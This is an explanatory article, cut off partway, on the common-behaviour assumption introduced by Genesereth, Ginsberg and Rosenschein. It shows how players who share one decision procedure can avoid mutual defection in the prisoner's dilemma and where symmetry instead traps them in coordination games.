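# Common-behaviour assumptions and cooperation in symmetric games

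## What does it mean to assume that all players decide in the same way?

Common behaviour is the assumption that all the players in a game use the same decision procedure, a rule that fixes a move for every game. Three computer scientists at Stanford University, Michael Genesereth, Matthew Ginsberg and Jeffrey Rosenschein, worked out its consequences in reports and papers between 1984 and 1986. They wanted to know how intelligent programs should act towards one another when they cannot exchange messages. They found that players who make this assumption can avoid some outcomes that are bad for everyone and that ordinary game-theoretic reasoning does not avoid. The best-known is mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma.

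### Games, moves and payoffs

In mathematics, a game has a set of players, a list of legal moves for each player, and payoffs. A joint move contains one move for each player and determines each player's payoff. Payoffs are numbers that represent how much a player wants an outcome, and they need not measure selfish gain. Charitable players can face the same difficulties as greedy ones, provided that their aims differ from one another's.

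When there are two players, a table can hold the whole game. Game theorists call it a payoff matrix. One player, Row, chooses a row, and the other, Column, chooses a column. In each cell the first number is Row's payoff and the second is Column's. Here is the prisoner's dilemma:

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Row defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

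In the usual story behind the numbers, two people are arrested for the same robbery and held in separate cells. A prosecutor offers each of them the same bargain. If one confesses and the other stays silent, the one who confesses goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both go to prison but get early parole. If both stay silent, the prosecutor can convict them only on a minor firearms charge. Staying silent is cooperation (with the accomplice, not the police), and confessing is defection.

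If Column cooperates, Row gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If Column defects, Row gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Defection therefore strictly dominates cooperation, meaning that it gives a player a higher payoff whatever the other player does. A move weakly dominates another if it is never worse and is better in at least one case. Column reasons the same way as Row, so both defect and each gets 1, although each could have had 3. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) points out that the players need to know only their own payoffs to reason this way.

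Mutual defection is also a Nash equilibrium, which means that no player can gain by changing their own move while the others keep theirs. It is the only one in this game, because either player can raise their payoff from 3 to 5 by defecting when both are cooperating, and a player who cooperates alone can raise theirs from 0 to 1 by switching to defection.

Pareto dominance compares joint moves instead of one player's options. A joint move is Pareto-dominated if some other joint move is at least as good for every player and better for at least one. Mutual cooperation, with 3 each, Pareto-dominates mutual defection, with 1 each. The other three joint moves are not Pareto-dominated, since switching from any of them to another makes at least one player worse off. The equilibrium, mutual defection, is therefore the only one of the four joint moves that both players would be better off replacing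 with another. With these payoffs, tossing a coin to decide who exploits whom would not improve on mutual cooperation, because each player would average 2.5, the mean of 5 and 0, which is less than 3.

This mismatch first drew attention to the game. In early 1950 Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, two mathematicians at the RAND Corporation, had a pair of colleagues play a game of this form a hundred times in a row. They saw this as a counterexample to the view that the Nash equilibria of a game are its natural solutions. John Nash read a draft of their report and objected that cooperation over a hundred rounds does not show that defection would be irrational in a single game. His objection still matters because much of the literature on cooperation depends on players being able to reward or punish each other's earlier moves in a repeated game. The argument from common behaviour does not rely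 on repetition, and it applies to players who meet only once.

The prisoner's dilemma with these payoffs is a symmetric game, meaning that payoffs depend on which moves the players make and not on who makes them. A lone defector gets 5 and a lone cooperator gets 0, whether that player is Row or Column. Dominance reasoning doesn't depend on symmetry, because it only compares each player's payoffs with that same player's other payoffs. If mutual cooperation were worth 4 to Column and still 3 to Row, the game would no longer be symmetric, but defection would still dominate for both players and both would still prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Symmetry becomes important once the players' ways of deciding are linked, because in a symmetric game both players face exactly the same problem.

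### Two places where rational players do badly

The Stanford group wanted to repair the result of the prisoner's dilemma, which depends on assuming that Column's move stays fixed while Row considers the alternatives. Row works through the table one column at a time, comparing 5 with 3 if Column cooperates and 1 with 0 if Column defects. Row never compares the 3 from mutual cooperation with the 1 from mutual defection, because these payoffs are in different columns.

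Their other example contains no conflict at all. Both players receive the same payoff in every cell, and the numbers are 7, 4, 5 and 6. They called it the "best plan" game:

| | Column plays c | Column plays d |
|---|---|---|
| **Row plays a** | 7, 7 | 4, 4 |
| **Row plays b** | 5, 5 | 6, 6 |

It is obvious from this table that Row should play a and Column should play c, which gives both 7, but this is hard to derive from the assumption that the players are rational. Row does better with a if Column plays c (7 against 5), but better with b if Column plays d (6 against 4). Neither of Row's moves dominates the other, and the same is true of Column's. Both (a, c) and (b, d) are Nash equilibria. If Row expects d, Row is right to play b, and if Column expects b, Column is right to play d. Both then get 6 instead of 7, even though each reasoned correctly from what they expected.

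Some familiar rules of thumb do not help. If Row regards Column's two moves as equally likely, a and b both have an expected payoff of 5.5. If both players choose the move with the best worst case, Row picks b, which guarantees 5 while a guarantees only 4, and Column picks c for the same reason. Each then gets 5, which is worse than either equilibrium.

Knowing that the other player is rational does not rule out either action, because a rational Column might play c or d, depending on what Column expects of Row. The best outcome follows only if something connects the players' expectations, and rationality in the ordinary sense does not.

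The best plan game is not symmetric, even though both players always get the same payoff, because it matters who makes which move. If Row takes the first move on the list and Column the second, both get 4, but if they swap moves, both get 5. Identical interests therefore don't guarantee symmetric positions, and the effect of common behaviour depends on the positions.

### From benevolent agents to conflicting goals

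The best plan game looks trivial partly because one imagines two players on the same side, who would simply settle on the 7. Designers of early systems in distributed artificial intelligence, the study of how several programs can work on a problem together, made a similar assumption. They normally built all the programs for a common purpose. In an account of early multiagent research at the Hebrew University, Rosenschein writes that his group coined the term "benevolent agents" for the components of such systems and did the first work in AI to use game theory on interactions between agents.

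Stanford University's *Intelligent Agents Project* (1985), the final report on a contract with the US Office of Naval Research, describes how the Stanford group gradually came to study conflicting goals. The project's main application was modest, an intelligent interface to a computer's operating system. The group's work on interaction began with master and slave agents, where one agent could specify in full what another was to do, and the problem was to put their activities in the right order. The researchers then studied agents with identical goals but incomplete or conflicting pictures of the world, for whom the problem was what to communicate. They turned last to fully autonomous agents that might pursue conflicting goals. According to the report, AI researchers had left such questions nearly untouched until then. This is the project's own assessment of its novelty, made to its sponsor,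 and it covers only the AI literature, since game theorists had studied conflicting goals for decades.

Genesereth, Ginsberg and Rosenschein wrote the first of the reports on autonomous agents, "Cooperation without Communication", in September 1984. They followed it in November with "Solving the Prisoner's Dilemma", and Ginsberg alone wrote "Decision Procedures" in May 1985. In August 1986, the three presented the work at the national AI conference in Philadelphia in *Cooperation Without Communication* (Genesereth, Ginsberg and Rosenschein, 1986), which is easy to confuse with their first report because the two share a title.

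In a parallel line of work, Rosenschein and Genesereth (1984), in *Deals Among Rational Agents*, added communication and promises, and presented the result as a generalisation of the earlier work without communication. Rosenschein names the published version of this paper, from 1985, as the first article to bring game theory into AI, though the unpublished report of September 1984 came before it. Rosenschein's doctoral thesis of October 1985, *Rational interaction*, covers agents with and without communication and explicitly drops the assumption that agents have "identical or nonconflicting goals".

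A designer who stops assuming that the other agents are benevolent must either assume something else about them or treat their moves as unpredictable. The thesis replaces benevolence with a hierarchy of assumptions about rationality, and works out what follows when an agent believes that a given level describes the others.

### Judging procedures instead of moves

Game theorists usually ask whether a move is rational in the game at hand, but the Stanford group came to ask whether a whole decision procedure is rational.

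A decision procedure is a function that takes any game, together with the player's position in it, and returns a legal move for that player. Two examples are "always make the first move on the list" and "make a dominant move if there is one, and otherwise the move with the best worst case". This is a natural way to describe programs, because a programmer chooses the procedure once, without foreseeing each situation in which the program will run.

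The notation is short. Write D for a procedure, g for a game and i for a player. Then pay(i, D, g) is the payoff that player i receives in game g by using D. With this one can define what it is for a procedure to be irrational. D is irrational for player i if there is another procedure D′ such that

- pay(i, D′, g) ≥ pay(i, D, g) for every game g, and
- pay(i, D′, g) > pay(i, D, g) for at least one game g.

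This is weak dominance again, with procedures in place of moves and games in place of the other player's choices. The standard is lenient, because a procedure that does badly in some games is still undominated as long as every rival does worse than it in some other game. The standard also doesn't weight games by how often they occur.

However, this definition is incomplete, because pay(i, D, g) depends on how the other players decide. In the prisoner's dilemma, a procedure that returns "defect" earns Row either 5 or 1, depending on what Column does. Comparing D with D′ also requires an assumption about what the others would do if player i used D′ instead. Different assumptions about the others produce different values for pay(i, D, g), and therefore different verdicts on which procedures are irrational.

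### What a player may assume about the others

Minimal rationality is the least demanding of the assumptions. Under it, players avoid irrational choices, but their choices may be related in any way. On its own, it rules out very little. If Row knows nothing about how Column's move might vary with Row's, Row can safely rule out a move only when its best possible payoff is lower than the worst possible payoff of some other move. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation yields 0 or 3 and defection yields 1 or 5. These ranges overlap, so Row can rule out neither move. The same is true in the best plan game, where move a yields 4 or 7 and move b yields 5 or 6.

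The standard argument for defection also requires independent behaviour, the assumption that changing one player's procedure leaves the others' procedures unchanged. Suppose two procedures agree in every game except the prisoner's dilemma, where one returns "cooperate" and the other "defect". With Column's procedure held fixed, Row earns 5 from the defecting procedure and 3 from the cooperating one if Column cooperates, and 1 and 0 respectively if Column defects. The two procedures earn the same in all other games, so the cooperating procedure is irrational and independent reasoners defect. Most textbooks do not list independence among their assumptions, because reading a payoff matrix one column at a time already builds it in.

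Under separate rationality, roughly, a player may assume that each of the other players is individually rational too, and may rule out their bad moves before choosing. To see what this adds, suppose that Column's payoff for defecting alone in the dilemma falls from 5 to 2 and nothing else changes. Column now has no dominant move, since cooperation is better against a cooperator (3 rather than 2) and defection is better against a defector (1 rather than 0). But defection still dominates for Row. A Column player who relies on Row's rationality can predict that Row will defect, and so defects as well, which leaves both with a payoff of 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls games of this type common knowledge dilemmas. In the best plan game, separate rationality doesn't help a player choose, because there are no bad moves to rule out.

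Common behaviour is a different kind of assumption. It concerns the relation between the players' procedures, and requires them all to be the same. The value of pay(i, D, g) is then what player i receives when everybody uses D. The two procedures compared earlier differ only in the prisoner's dilemma. Because that game looks the same from both positions, a single procedure that does not randomise must return the same move to both players. Each gets 3 if it returns "cooperate" and 1 if it returns "defect", so the defecting procedure is now the irrational one. The payoffs and the definition of irrationality are unchanged, and Row still cares only about Row's own payoff. But a change in Row's procedure now comes with the same change in Column's, so the comparison is between mutual cooperation and mutual defection.

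The assumption that all players decide in the same way must hold for the alternatives they consider as well as for what they actually do. When player i asks what would happen with D′ in place of D, the answer must be calculated with every player using D′. Two players who run identical programs could still behave independently, because if someone rewrote one program, the other would stay the same. Much of the later disagreement about arguments of this type, including related ones that the philosopher Lawrence Davis and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter published before 1984, is about when a player is entitled to calculate this way.

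Players who use the same procedure can make different moves, because the procedure takes the player's position as part of its input. In the best plan game, for example, Row and Column are in different positions, so one procedure can return a for Row's position and c for Column's. No other pair of moves is as good for either player. So common behaviour also gives the players a reason to settle on the 7, which knowledge of each other's rationality could not do.

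The names of these assumptions changed. In the 1984 report, the group used "common rationality" for what is here called common behaviour, and minimal rationality where the abstract of *Cooperation Without Communication* (1986) has "basic rationality". The order of presentation also differs. Ginsberg's report is built around procedures from its title onwards. The conference paper starts with constraints on the actions of agents, then considers "various assumptions about independence", and only then extends the definition of rationality "from individual actions to decision procedures". This order lets a reader see the benefit of moving from actions to procedures.

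"Behaviour" is the better word because the assumption doesn't require anyone to be rational. Two copies of a program that always defects satisfy it, and each gets a payoff of 1 every time they play. To exclude them, one has to apply the test of irrationality to their shared procedure.

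## How does the proof that such agents avoid mutual harm work?

The proof has the same structure as the ordinary argument for defecting. In both, one changes what a decision procedure returns in one game and compares a player's payoffs before and after. They differ in whether the other players' moves also change. The ordinary argument is simpler, so it comes first.

### Case analysis under independent behaviour

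The Stanford group called the ordinary argument "case analysis" because a player considers the others' possible moves one case at a time. As a theorem, it states that a procedure is irrational under independent behaviour if it returns a strictly dominated move.

Suppose procedure D returns a strictly dominated move to player i in game g. Let D′ be the procedure that returns the dominating move in that case and is otherwise identical to D.

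1. In every game other than g, player i makes the same move under D′ as under D. By independence, the others also move as before, so player i's payoff is the same.
2. In g, the others again move as before, whatever their moves were. Player i's new move pays more than the old one against every combination of their moves, so it pays more against this one.
3. D′ therefore never pays player i less than D, and in g it pays more. By the definition of irrationality, D is irrational for player i.

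Steps 1 and 2 both need independence. In step 1, when player i changes a move in one game, the others' play must stay the same in all games, including those where player i has changed nothing. In step 2, independence keeps Row in the same column of the table while Row compares two moves.

Suppose, for example, that Column cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma and Row considers switching from cooperation to defection there. Suppose also that if Row's procedure were different in this way, Column's would be different too, returning d instead of c in the best plan game. Row would then gain 2 in the dilemma (5 instead of 3) but lose 3 in the best plan game (4 instead of 7). Neither of Row's procedures would dominate the other, so the proof would fail. This can happen even if nobody plays twice, as long as a Row with a different procedure would face a Column with a different procedure.

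The dominance also has to be strict. If two moves give the same payoff in some column, the other player may always choose that column, and then switching gains nothing.

Rosenschein and Genesereth illustrate case analysis with a game in which the players' positions differ:

| | Column plays left | Column plays right |
|---|---|---|
| **Row plays top** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |
| **Row plays bottom** | 3, 5 | 0, 1 |

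Top strictly dominates bottom for Row, who gets 4 rather than 3 if Column plays left and 2 rather than 0 if Column plays right. Column has no dominant move. But if Column knows that Row is rational and moves independently, Column can expect Row to play top and so plays right. Each player gets 2. If they had played bottom and left, Row would have got 3 and Column 5. Independent reasoning can therefore harm both players even when only one of them has a dominant move.

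### The cooperation theorem

The group's main result is that, under common behaviour, players who avoid irrational procedures will not make any Pareto-dominated joint move. A joint move x in a game g is Pareto-dominated if another joint move y is at least as good for every player and better for at least one.

Suppose that the players share a procedure D, which leads them to x in g. The proof constructs a rival procedure D′ that leads them to y instead and differs from D only in g and its permuted versions, which are the same game with the players in different positions. A two-player game has two versions, including the original, and a three-player game has six. A procedure depends on a player's position but not on who the player is, so D leads to x in all of these versions and D′ leads to y in all of them.

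Now take any player i and compare the payoffs.

1. In games other than g and its permuted versions, everybody moves as before, and player i's payoff is the same.
2. In each version of g, all the players switch from x to y together, because under common behaviour a change in player i's procedure is a change in everyone's. Whichever position player i has, y pays at least as much there as x.
3. At least one position gains from the switch, and in at least one version player i is in that position. There, player i's payoff rises.

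So D′ always gives player i a payoff at least as high as D does, and sometimes a higher one, which makes D irrational for player i. Since i could be any player, D is irrational for all of them.

The proof uses the common-behaviour assumption in step 2. Under independent behaviour, player i would switch alone while the others kept to their parts of x, and the theorem's premise does not cover the resulting outcome. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, a player who switches alone from mutual defection to cooperation gets 0. The proof does not address whether a real player is entitled to expect the others to switch too. It also assumes that y is attainable, meaning that players with identical procedures can produce it.

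### Why the proof permutes the players

A small example shows what goes wrong if one makes the replacement only in the original game. Row leaves a building shortly before Column arrives, and can either leave the hallway light on or switch it off. Row gets 2 in both cases. Column gets 3 if the light is on and 0 if it is off, and has no decision to make. Here are the payoffs in this game and in the version where the players have changed places:

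| | Light off | Light on |
|---|---|---|
| **Row leaves, Column arrives** | Row 2, Column 0 | Row 2, Column 3 |
| **Column leaves, Row arrives** | Row 0, Column 2 | Row 3, Column 2 |

Leaving the light on Pareto-dominates switching it off, but only Column gains. If the two procedures differed only in the game where Row leaves first, Row would get the same payoff from both, so neither would be irrational for Row. But when the replacement covers both versions of the game, Row gets 2 and 3 from the procedure that leaves the light on and only 2 and 0 from the one that switches it off, so Row has a selfish reason to reject the latter.

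The conclusion also follows without permuting the players if we assume that Column is rational too. The procedure that switches the light off is bad for Column, and because the players share their procedure, Column's rejection would be enough to rule it out. But Row cannot infer from common behaviour alone that Column is rational. The permuted versions let Row reject the procedure based on Row's own payoffs.

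These versions are not future rounds of play. The argument is the same if Row and Column meet only once and Row leaves first, because the definition of irrationality compares procedures over all games, including those that never take place.

Independent players have no such reason to leave the light on. If Row changes what Row does when leaving, Column's habits stay the same, and so do Row's payoffs in both versions. Case analysis therefore gives Row no reason either to switch the light off or to leave it on. Two rational, independent players could leave each other without light, even though neither would lose anything by leaving it on.

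### Cooperation and coordination

In the prisoner's dilemma, the theorem excludes mutual defection but not the two outcomes in which one player exploits the other, because neither of these is Pareto-dominated. A shared procedure that does not randomise must give both players the same move, so symmetry excludes those two outcomes and leaves only mutual cooperation.

*Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* (Fourny, 2017) describes similar reasoning in Hofstadter's account of superrational players. Because the game is symmetric, both players must make the same move, so the outcome lies on the diagonal of the table. The players then pick the best outcome on the diagonal. The Stanford proof also arrives at mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, but its central theorem does not require the game to be symmetric.

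The theorem also has a corollary about coordination. If one joint move Pareto-dominates all the others, players with common behaviour will make it, again provided that they avoid irrational procedures and that the move is attainable. This follows because the theorem excludes every other joint move, and a procedure must always return a legal move.

In the best plan game, by the corollary, Row should play a and Column should play c, which gives each player a payoff of 7. The corollary rules out (b, d), even though this is a Nash equilibrium.

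The players' interests do not have to coincide everywhere for the corollary to apply. They only have to agree on what is best, as in another game that Rosenschein and Genesereth discuss:

| | Column plays left | Column plays right |
|---|---|---|
| **Row plays top** | 4, 4 | 1, 2 |
| **Row plays bottom** | 3, 1 | 2, 3 |

Row's second-best outcome, with a payoff of 3, is Column's worst. But top and left together give each player the highest payoff in the table, so by the corollary the players choose them. Rosenschein and Genesereth took this game from a taxonomy by the game theorists Rapoport and Guyer, who had assumed that players would choose such an outcome and called it "dictated by common sense". Rosenschein and Genesereth complained that game theorists took this kind of behaviour for granted without defining the rationality behind it. The corollary derives the choice from a stated assumption,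 common behaviour. But this assumption is much stronger than the one Rapoport and Guyer made, so someone who doubts that players will find the best outcome may also doubt common behaviour.

The group also solved the best plan game using a different assumption, which it called informed rationality: each player expects the others to respond rationally to whatever move that player makes. If Row plays a, Column responds with c and Row gets 7. If Row plays b, Column responds with d and Row gets 6. Row therefore plays a. The same assumption does not lead to cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, where defection is Column's best response to either move. Row would get 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, and so would defect. To reach mutual cooperation, Row has to expect Column's move not only to depend on Row's but to match it, even where another response would give Column a higher payoff.

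### What remains open when positions differ

The theorem excludes some joint moves, but in many games it leaves more than one possible. Suppose again that mutual cooperation in the dilemma is worth 4 to Column and still 3 to Row. Mutual defection is still Pareto-dominated, so the theorem excludes it. But the players' positions are no longer the same, so a single procedure can have Row defect and Column cooperate. In this game, the theorem guarantees only that at least one player cooperates.

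The player who cooperates alone gets 0, which is less than the 1 that each player would get from mutual defection. The test of irrationality still does not reject a procedure with this result. A procedure that makes Column the victim gives a player 5 in Row's position and 0 in Column's. A procedure that makes both players defect gives 1 in either position, and one that makes both cooperate gives 3 in Row's position and 4 in Column's. The first procedure does better than each of the other two in Row's position and worse in Column's, so neither procedure dominates in either comparison.

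The procedure that makes Column the victim also neither dominates nor is dominated by one that makes Row the victim, since it yields 5 instead of 0 in Row's position but 0 instead of 5 in Column's. The theorem rules out outcomes where every player could have done better, but it does not rule out outcomes where one player is exploited. The argument from symmetry fails however small the asymmetry is, so it would still fail if mutual cooperation were worth 3.01 to Column instead of 4.

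In the game where independent reasoning gave both players 2, the theorem rules out that outcome because both do better with bottom and left, which gives Row 3 and Column 5. It also rules out bottom and right, which gives Row 0 and Column 1. That leaves bottom and left or top and left, the last of which gives Row 4 and Column 1. Column therefore plays left, but determining Row's move takes further assumptions.

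### Restricted case analysis and altruism

Under minimal rationality, a player can still rule out a move whose best payoff is lower than another move's worst payoff. The group called this restricted case analysis. In an example from Rosenschein and Genesereth, Row gets 1 or 0 from one move and 3 or 2 from the other, so Row can choose the better move even if Column moves at random or out of malice. The group proved that this reasoning is sound for judging single moves.

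The argument for switching to the better move fails when one judges whole procedures. The switch guarantees Row a gain in the game where Row makes it, but the definition of irrationality also requires that Row lose nothing in any other game. Row can't be sure of that if the others' procedures may vary with Row's in unknown ways. Under common behaviour, Row knows that the others will make the same switch when they are in Row's position, and this can hurt Row.

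Suppose that the person leaving now gets 1 with the hallway light on and 2 with it off, while the person arriving still gets 3 with it on and 0 with it off. By restricted case analysis, Row should switch the light off, since 2 is more than 1 and nothing Column does can affect either payoff. Under common behaviour, however, a procedure that switches the light off gives Row 1 more when Row leaves first but 3 less when Column does. It does not dominate the procedure that leaves the light on, so leaving it on is not irrational.

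This is why the group said that common behaviour permits altruism without requiring it. A player who leaves the light on gives something up for someone who cannot return the favour in that game. But switching the light off is not irrational either, because it gives a higher payoff in the version where Row leaves first. Requiring altruism would mean weighing the two versions against each other. If Row were equally likely to be in either position, leaving the light on would give an average payoff of 2 and switching it off would give 1, but the definition of irrationality contains no such probabilities.

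The condition behind restricted case analysis appears under another name in a later paper, *Game Theory with Translucent Players* (Halpern and Pass, 2013). The paper studies players who may believe that if they changed their own strategy, the others would change theirs too. In one example, two firms are deciding whether to sue each other. Suing brings a small reward and being sued brings a large penalty, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Each firm thinks its decision to sue might leak, in which case the other would sue too. With a reward of 1, a penalty of 20 and a one-in-ten chance of a leak, a firm that sues a cooperative rival expects to gain 1 and lose 2, so both firms can rationally cooperate.

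Halpern and Pass call a strategy minimax dominated if its best payoff is lower than the worst payoff of some alternative. They assume that all players are rational, that each believes the others would stay rational even if that player switched strategies, and that they hold corresponding beliefs about one another's beliefs at every level. If players can hold any beliefs about how others would react to a switch, the strategies consistent with these assumptions are exactly those that survive repeated removal of minimax dominated strategies. If instead a switch by one player leaves the others' strategies and beliefs unchanged, the consistent strategies are the usual rationalizable ones. In the prisoner's dilemma, only defection is rationalizable.

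In the prisoner's dilemma, the payoff ranges of the two moves overlap, so neither move is minimax dominated. Translucent players may therefore make either move, depending on what they believe. Common behaviour gives a definite answer because it specifies how the other player's move would change. The two approaches also differ over the costly light. Halpern and Pass compare strategies within one game, where leaving the light on is minimax dominated, so their players would switch it off. The possibility of altruism therefore depends on judging a procedure by how it treats a player in every position, as well as on a link between the players' moves.

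### Binding promises as an alternative

In December 1984, Rosenschein and Genesereth were more cautious about the general claim that rational players avoid every dominated joint move. They wrote that it "could not be proven" without communication, because players who see several best moves may have no way to settle on the same one. They proved a related result that assumes communication and binding promises but does not need common behaviour.

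In their model, each player submits a move and, separately, a list of joint moves they would accept. If exactly one joint move is on everyone's list, it becomes binding. If there are several, a fair arbiter picks which one becomes binding. If there are none, the players make the moves they submitted. A rational player who accepts one joint move must also accept any other that gives them at least as high a payoff.

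Suppose that joint move y is better than x for everyone, and that Row is deciding whether to list x. If Column has not listed x, then x could not have become binding, so Row loses nothing by leaving it out. If Column has listed x, then Column has also listed y, which is better for Column. Row can list y, leave out x and do at least as well. Either way, Row has a rational list without x. This argument holds Column's list fixed while Row considers different ones, so it is a form of independent reasoning.

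In the prisoner's dilemma, Row would most like to defect while Column cooperates, but knows that a rational Column will not accept this. Row therefore loses nothing by adding mutual cooperation to the list, and may raise its payoff from 1 to 3. Column reasons in the same way, so mutual cooperation is on both lists, and the deal binds them both. Unlike the proof from common behaviour, this approach requires a way for the players to exchange offers and someone to enforce the result.

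## When does symmetry help the players, and when does it trap them?

In the prisoner's dilemma, symmetry works in the players' favour, because it removes the two outcomes in which one player exploits the other. In some other symmetric games, however, the good outcomes are the ones that symmetry removes. Ginsberg gave an example in "Decision Procedures", the report of May 1985. Two players each choose a or b, and both get 1 if their moves differ and 0 if they match:

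| | Column plays a | Column plays b |
|---|---|---|
| **Row plays a** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| **Row plays b** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |

Two people walking towards each other down a narrow corridor are in a game like this if a means stepping towards the north wall and b towards the south wall. They can pass only if they choose different walls.

### Why the better joint move has to be attainable

When both players make the same move, each gets 0, and each would have got 1 if one of them had moved differently. Both matching outcomes are therefore Pareto-dominated, and the cooperation theorem, as printed in 1985, would exclude them. But the game looks the same from either position, so a shared procedure that does not randomise must give both players the same move. The theorem would then exclude every outcome these players can reach, even though their procedure must return a legal move.

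The proof breaks down where it constructs the rival procedure D′, which is supposed to lead the players to the better joint move. Here D′ would have to return a to Row and b to Column for the same input, so no such procedure exists. The theorem holds only if the dominating joint move is also attainable.

In a symmetric game, let v(m) be the payoff that each player gets when everybody makes move m. The corrected claim is that, under common behaviour, a procedure that returns m in such a game is irrational if v(m′) > v(m) for some other move m′.

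The proof is a shorter version of the earlier one. Let D return m in the game, and let D′ return m′ there and agree with D everywhere else. Replacing D with D′ switches all the players from m to m′ together, so each gets v(m′) instead of v(m), and no other payoff changes. The proof doesn't need to permute the players, because swapping them in a symmetric game gives the same game. The argument also covers larger groups if any two players can swap places without changing the game.

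In the prisoner's dilemma, v is 3 for cooperation and 1 for defection, so the claim excludes defection. In Ginsberg's game, v is 0 for both moves, so the claim excludes neither. Players with common behaviour get 0 whichever move they make, even though both outcomes with a payoff of 1 are Nash equilibria. Common behaviour harms them here because two copies of a program that does not randomise never choose different walls, whereas two people who decide in unrelated ways sometimes do.

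### Telling the players apart

Ginsberg's term for games without this difficulty is "locally disambiguated". Roughly, the payoffs in such a game are enough for each player to work out which part of the better joint move is theirs. A small change to the payoffs gives the counterexample this property. Let e be a small positive number:

| | Column plays a | Column plays b |
|---|---|---|
| **Row plays a** | 0, 0 | 1+e, 1+e |
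| **Row plays b** | 1−e, 1−e | 0, 0 |

Row can now see that they can get 1+e only if Row plays a, and Column can see that this also requires Column to play b. Because their positions differ, the same procedure ("make your part of the best joint move") leads Row to play a and Column to play b. This joint move dominates all the others, and the players make it for the same reason that they settle on the 7 in the best plan game.

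Adding e lets identical procedures choose different moves only if it distinguishes the players, not just the moves. Suppose instead that, when the moves differ, whoever plays a gets 1+e and whoever plays b gets 1−e. The game is still symmetric, because it doesn't matter which player plays a. Identical procedures therefore still choose the same move and earn 0.

The repair is also fragile. However small e is, it raises the players' payoffs from 0 to more than 1, but only if both know which cell contains the larger number. If each player estimates the payoffs separately, with errors much larger than e, they may disagree about which cell is better. Each then aims for a different cell, so they make the same move and get 0. If their estimates are no better than guesses, they agree about half the time.

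A message, like a difference in payoffs, can let players settle on different moves. Rosenschein and Genesereth had already met this problem, which they called "multiple best plan", in a game where two joint moves are equally good for everyone and both require the players to do different things. It was the reason they doubted the general result, but they thought very little communication would solve it. The players could identify themselves and then follow a common rule, such as that the agent with the lowest name makes the lowest move on the list. If two programs have the numbers 4 and 9, program 4 plays a and program 9 plays b. They still use the same procedure, but with their numbers as part of the input. Each has to know the other's number as well as its own, since 4 might be the higher number in another pairing.

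Their system of binding offers solves the problem in another way. Each player lists the two best of the four joint moves. The lists agree, and the arbiter picks one of the two moves. This choice assigns the players their roles, so they don't need a rule about names, but the arbiter must be able to give them different instructions.

### Moves without shared names

The players in Ginsberg's game are trapped partly because they use the same names for the moves. If the two people in the corridor think in terms of left and right instead of north and south, a rule such as "keep left" takes them to different walls, because they face opposite directions. Renaming one player's moves in this way turns a game in which the players have to choose different moves into one in which they have to choose the same move.

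Vincent Crawford and Hans Haller studied coordination without shared names in 1990, asking when players who meet repeatedly can use the history of their play to settle on an equilibrium. Alós-Ferrer and Kuzmics (2008), in *Hidden Symmetries and Focal Points*, extended their definitions from coordination games to games in general. They imagine that each player consults a different game theorist, who writes the game down as a table with the moves in an arbitrary order. If two moves can be listed in the opposite order without changing the table of payoffs, they are symmetric, and advice to play "the first one" means nothing to someone whose table may list them the other way round.

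Suppose that two players use the same procedure, "make the first move on your list". With shared names they have the same list. With private names, let each list be in random order. Their average payoffs are as follows, if success pays 1 and failure pays 0:

| | Shared names | Private names |
|---|---|---|
| **Players need to match** | 1 | 1/2 |
| **Players need to differ** | 0 | 1/2 |

When players share names for their moves, identical procedures guarantee identical moves. This helps players who need to do the same thing and hurts those who need to do different things. When each player has private names for the moves, identical procedures can lead to different moves.

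Alós–Ferrer and Kuzmics illustrate the problem with four people seated around a table with four identical objects. Each person chooses an object without communicating, and each gets $12 if all four choose the same one. A consultant can recommend only that the player choose an object at random, with equal probability. The probability that the other three all choose the first player's object is then (1/4)³, or one in 64.

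With two players the chance is one in four, so each expects $3. Now suppose that one of the four objects pays x dollars instead of 12 when both choose it. Both players can identify this object, but the other three still look alike. If both choose at random among those three, they match a third of the time and average $4. The players should choose the odd object if x is more than 4, even if x is less than the $12 the others pay. A difference in appearance has the same effect as a difference in payoff. If all four objects pay $12 and one has a different shape, both players can choose that one and get $12.

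If two objects have one shape and two have another, the players can do better than chance only if they agree on which shape comes first. They then choose between two objects and match half the time. If the shapes are unfamiliar, nothing favours either one, since both appear equally often, and the players match one time in four.

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Computing Game Symmetries and Equilibria That Respect Them*, give a similar example with colours. Two players get 12 each if they both choose yellow, both choose blue or both choose green, and 10 each if they both choose red. Players who cannot distinguish yellow, blue and green should choose red, which gives them each 2 points less than matching on another colour would. Without the red option, they could average at most 4 each, 8 points less than if they matched.

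This loss disappears over time if the players meet repeatedly. In the first round, each can choose one of the three better colours at random. If they match, they repeat that colour. If not, each tosses a coin to decide between their own last colour and the other player's. Each coin-toss round has an even chance of producing a match, after which both earn 12 every round because the history of play has singled out one colour.

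Tewolde and colleagues also ask what happens if the three better colours pay 11.9, 12 and 12.1. No two colours are then strictly symmetric, so both players could choose the one that pays 12.1. But they cite an argument by the economist Eric van Damme that even slight uncertainty about the payoffs may justify both players picking red. The same doubt applies to Ginsberg's repair when e is small, because a difference in payoffs helps only if the players can rely on each other to notice it.

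### Private randomising

Players can also do better in Ginsberg's game by randomising. Suppose the shared procedure returns a probability instead of a move, and each player randomises privately. If both play a with probability p, their moves differ with probability 2p(1−p). This is largest when p is 1/2, which gives each player an expected payoff of 1/2. The corrected claim extends to this case if expected payoffs replace payoffs and common mixtures replace moves. A procedure that always returns a is now irrational, because tossing a fair coin would give each player an expected payoff of 1/2 instead of 0.

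A coin that both players can see would not help here, because identical procedures give the same move when both players see the same result. To get 1 every time, the players would need a device that gives them different instructions. In the colour game, by contrast, a public signal is enough. If a device picks yellow, blue or green at random and announces it to both players, they can always get 12.

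Randomising can also change the answer in the prisoner's dilemma. Let T be the payoff for defecting alone, R for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection and S for cooperating alone. If both players cooperate with probability p, each of them expects

f(p) = p²R + p(1−p)(T+S) + (1−p)²P.

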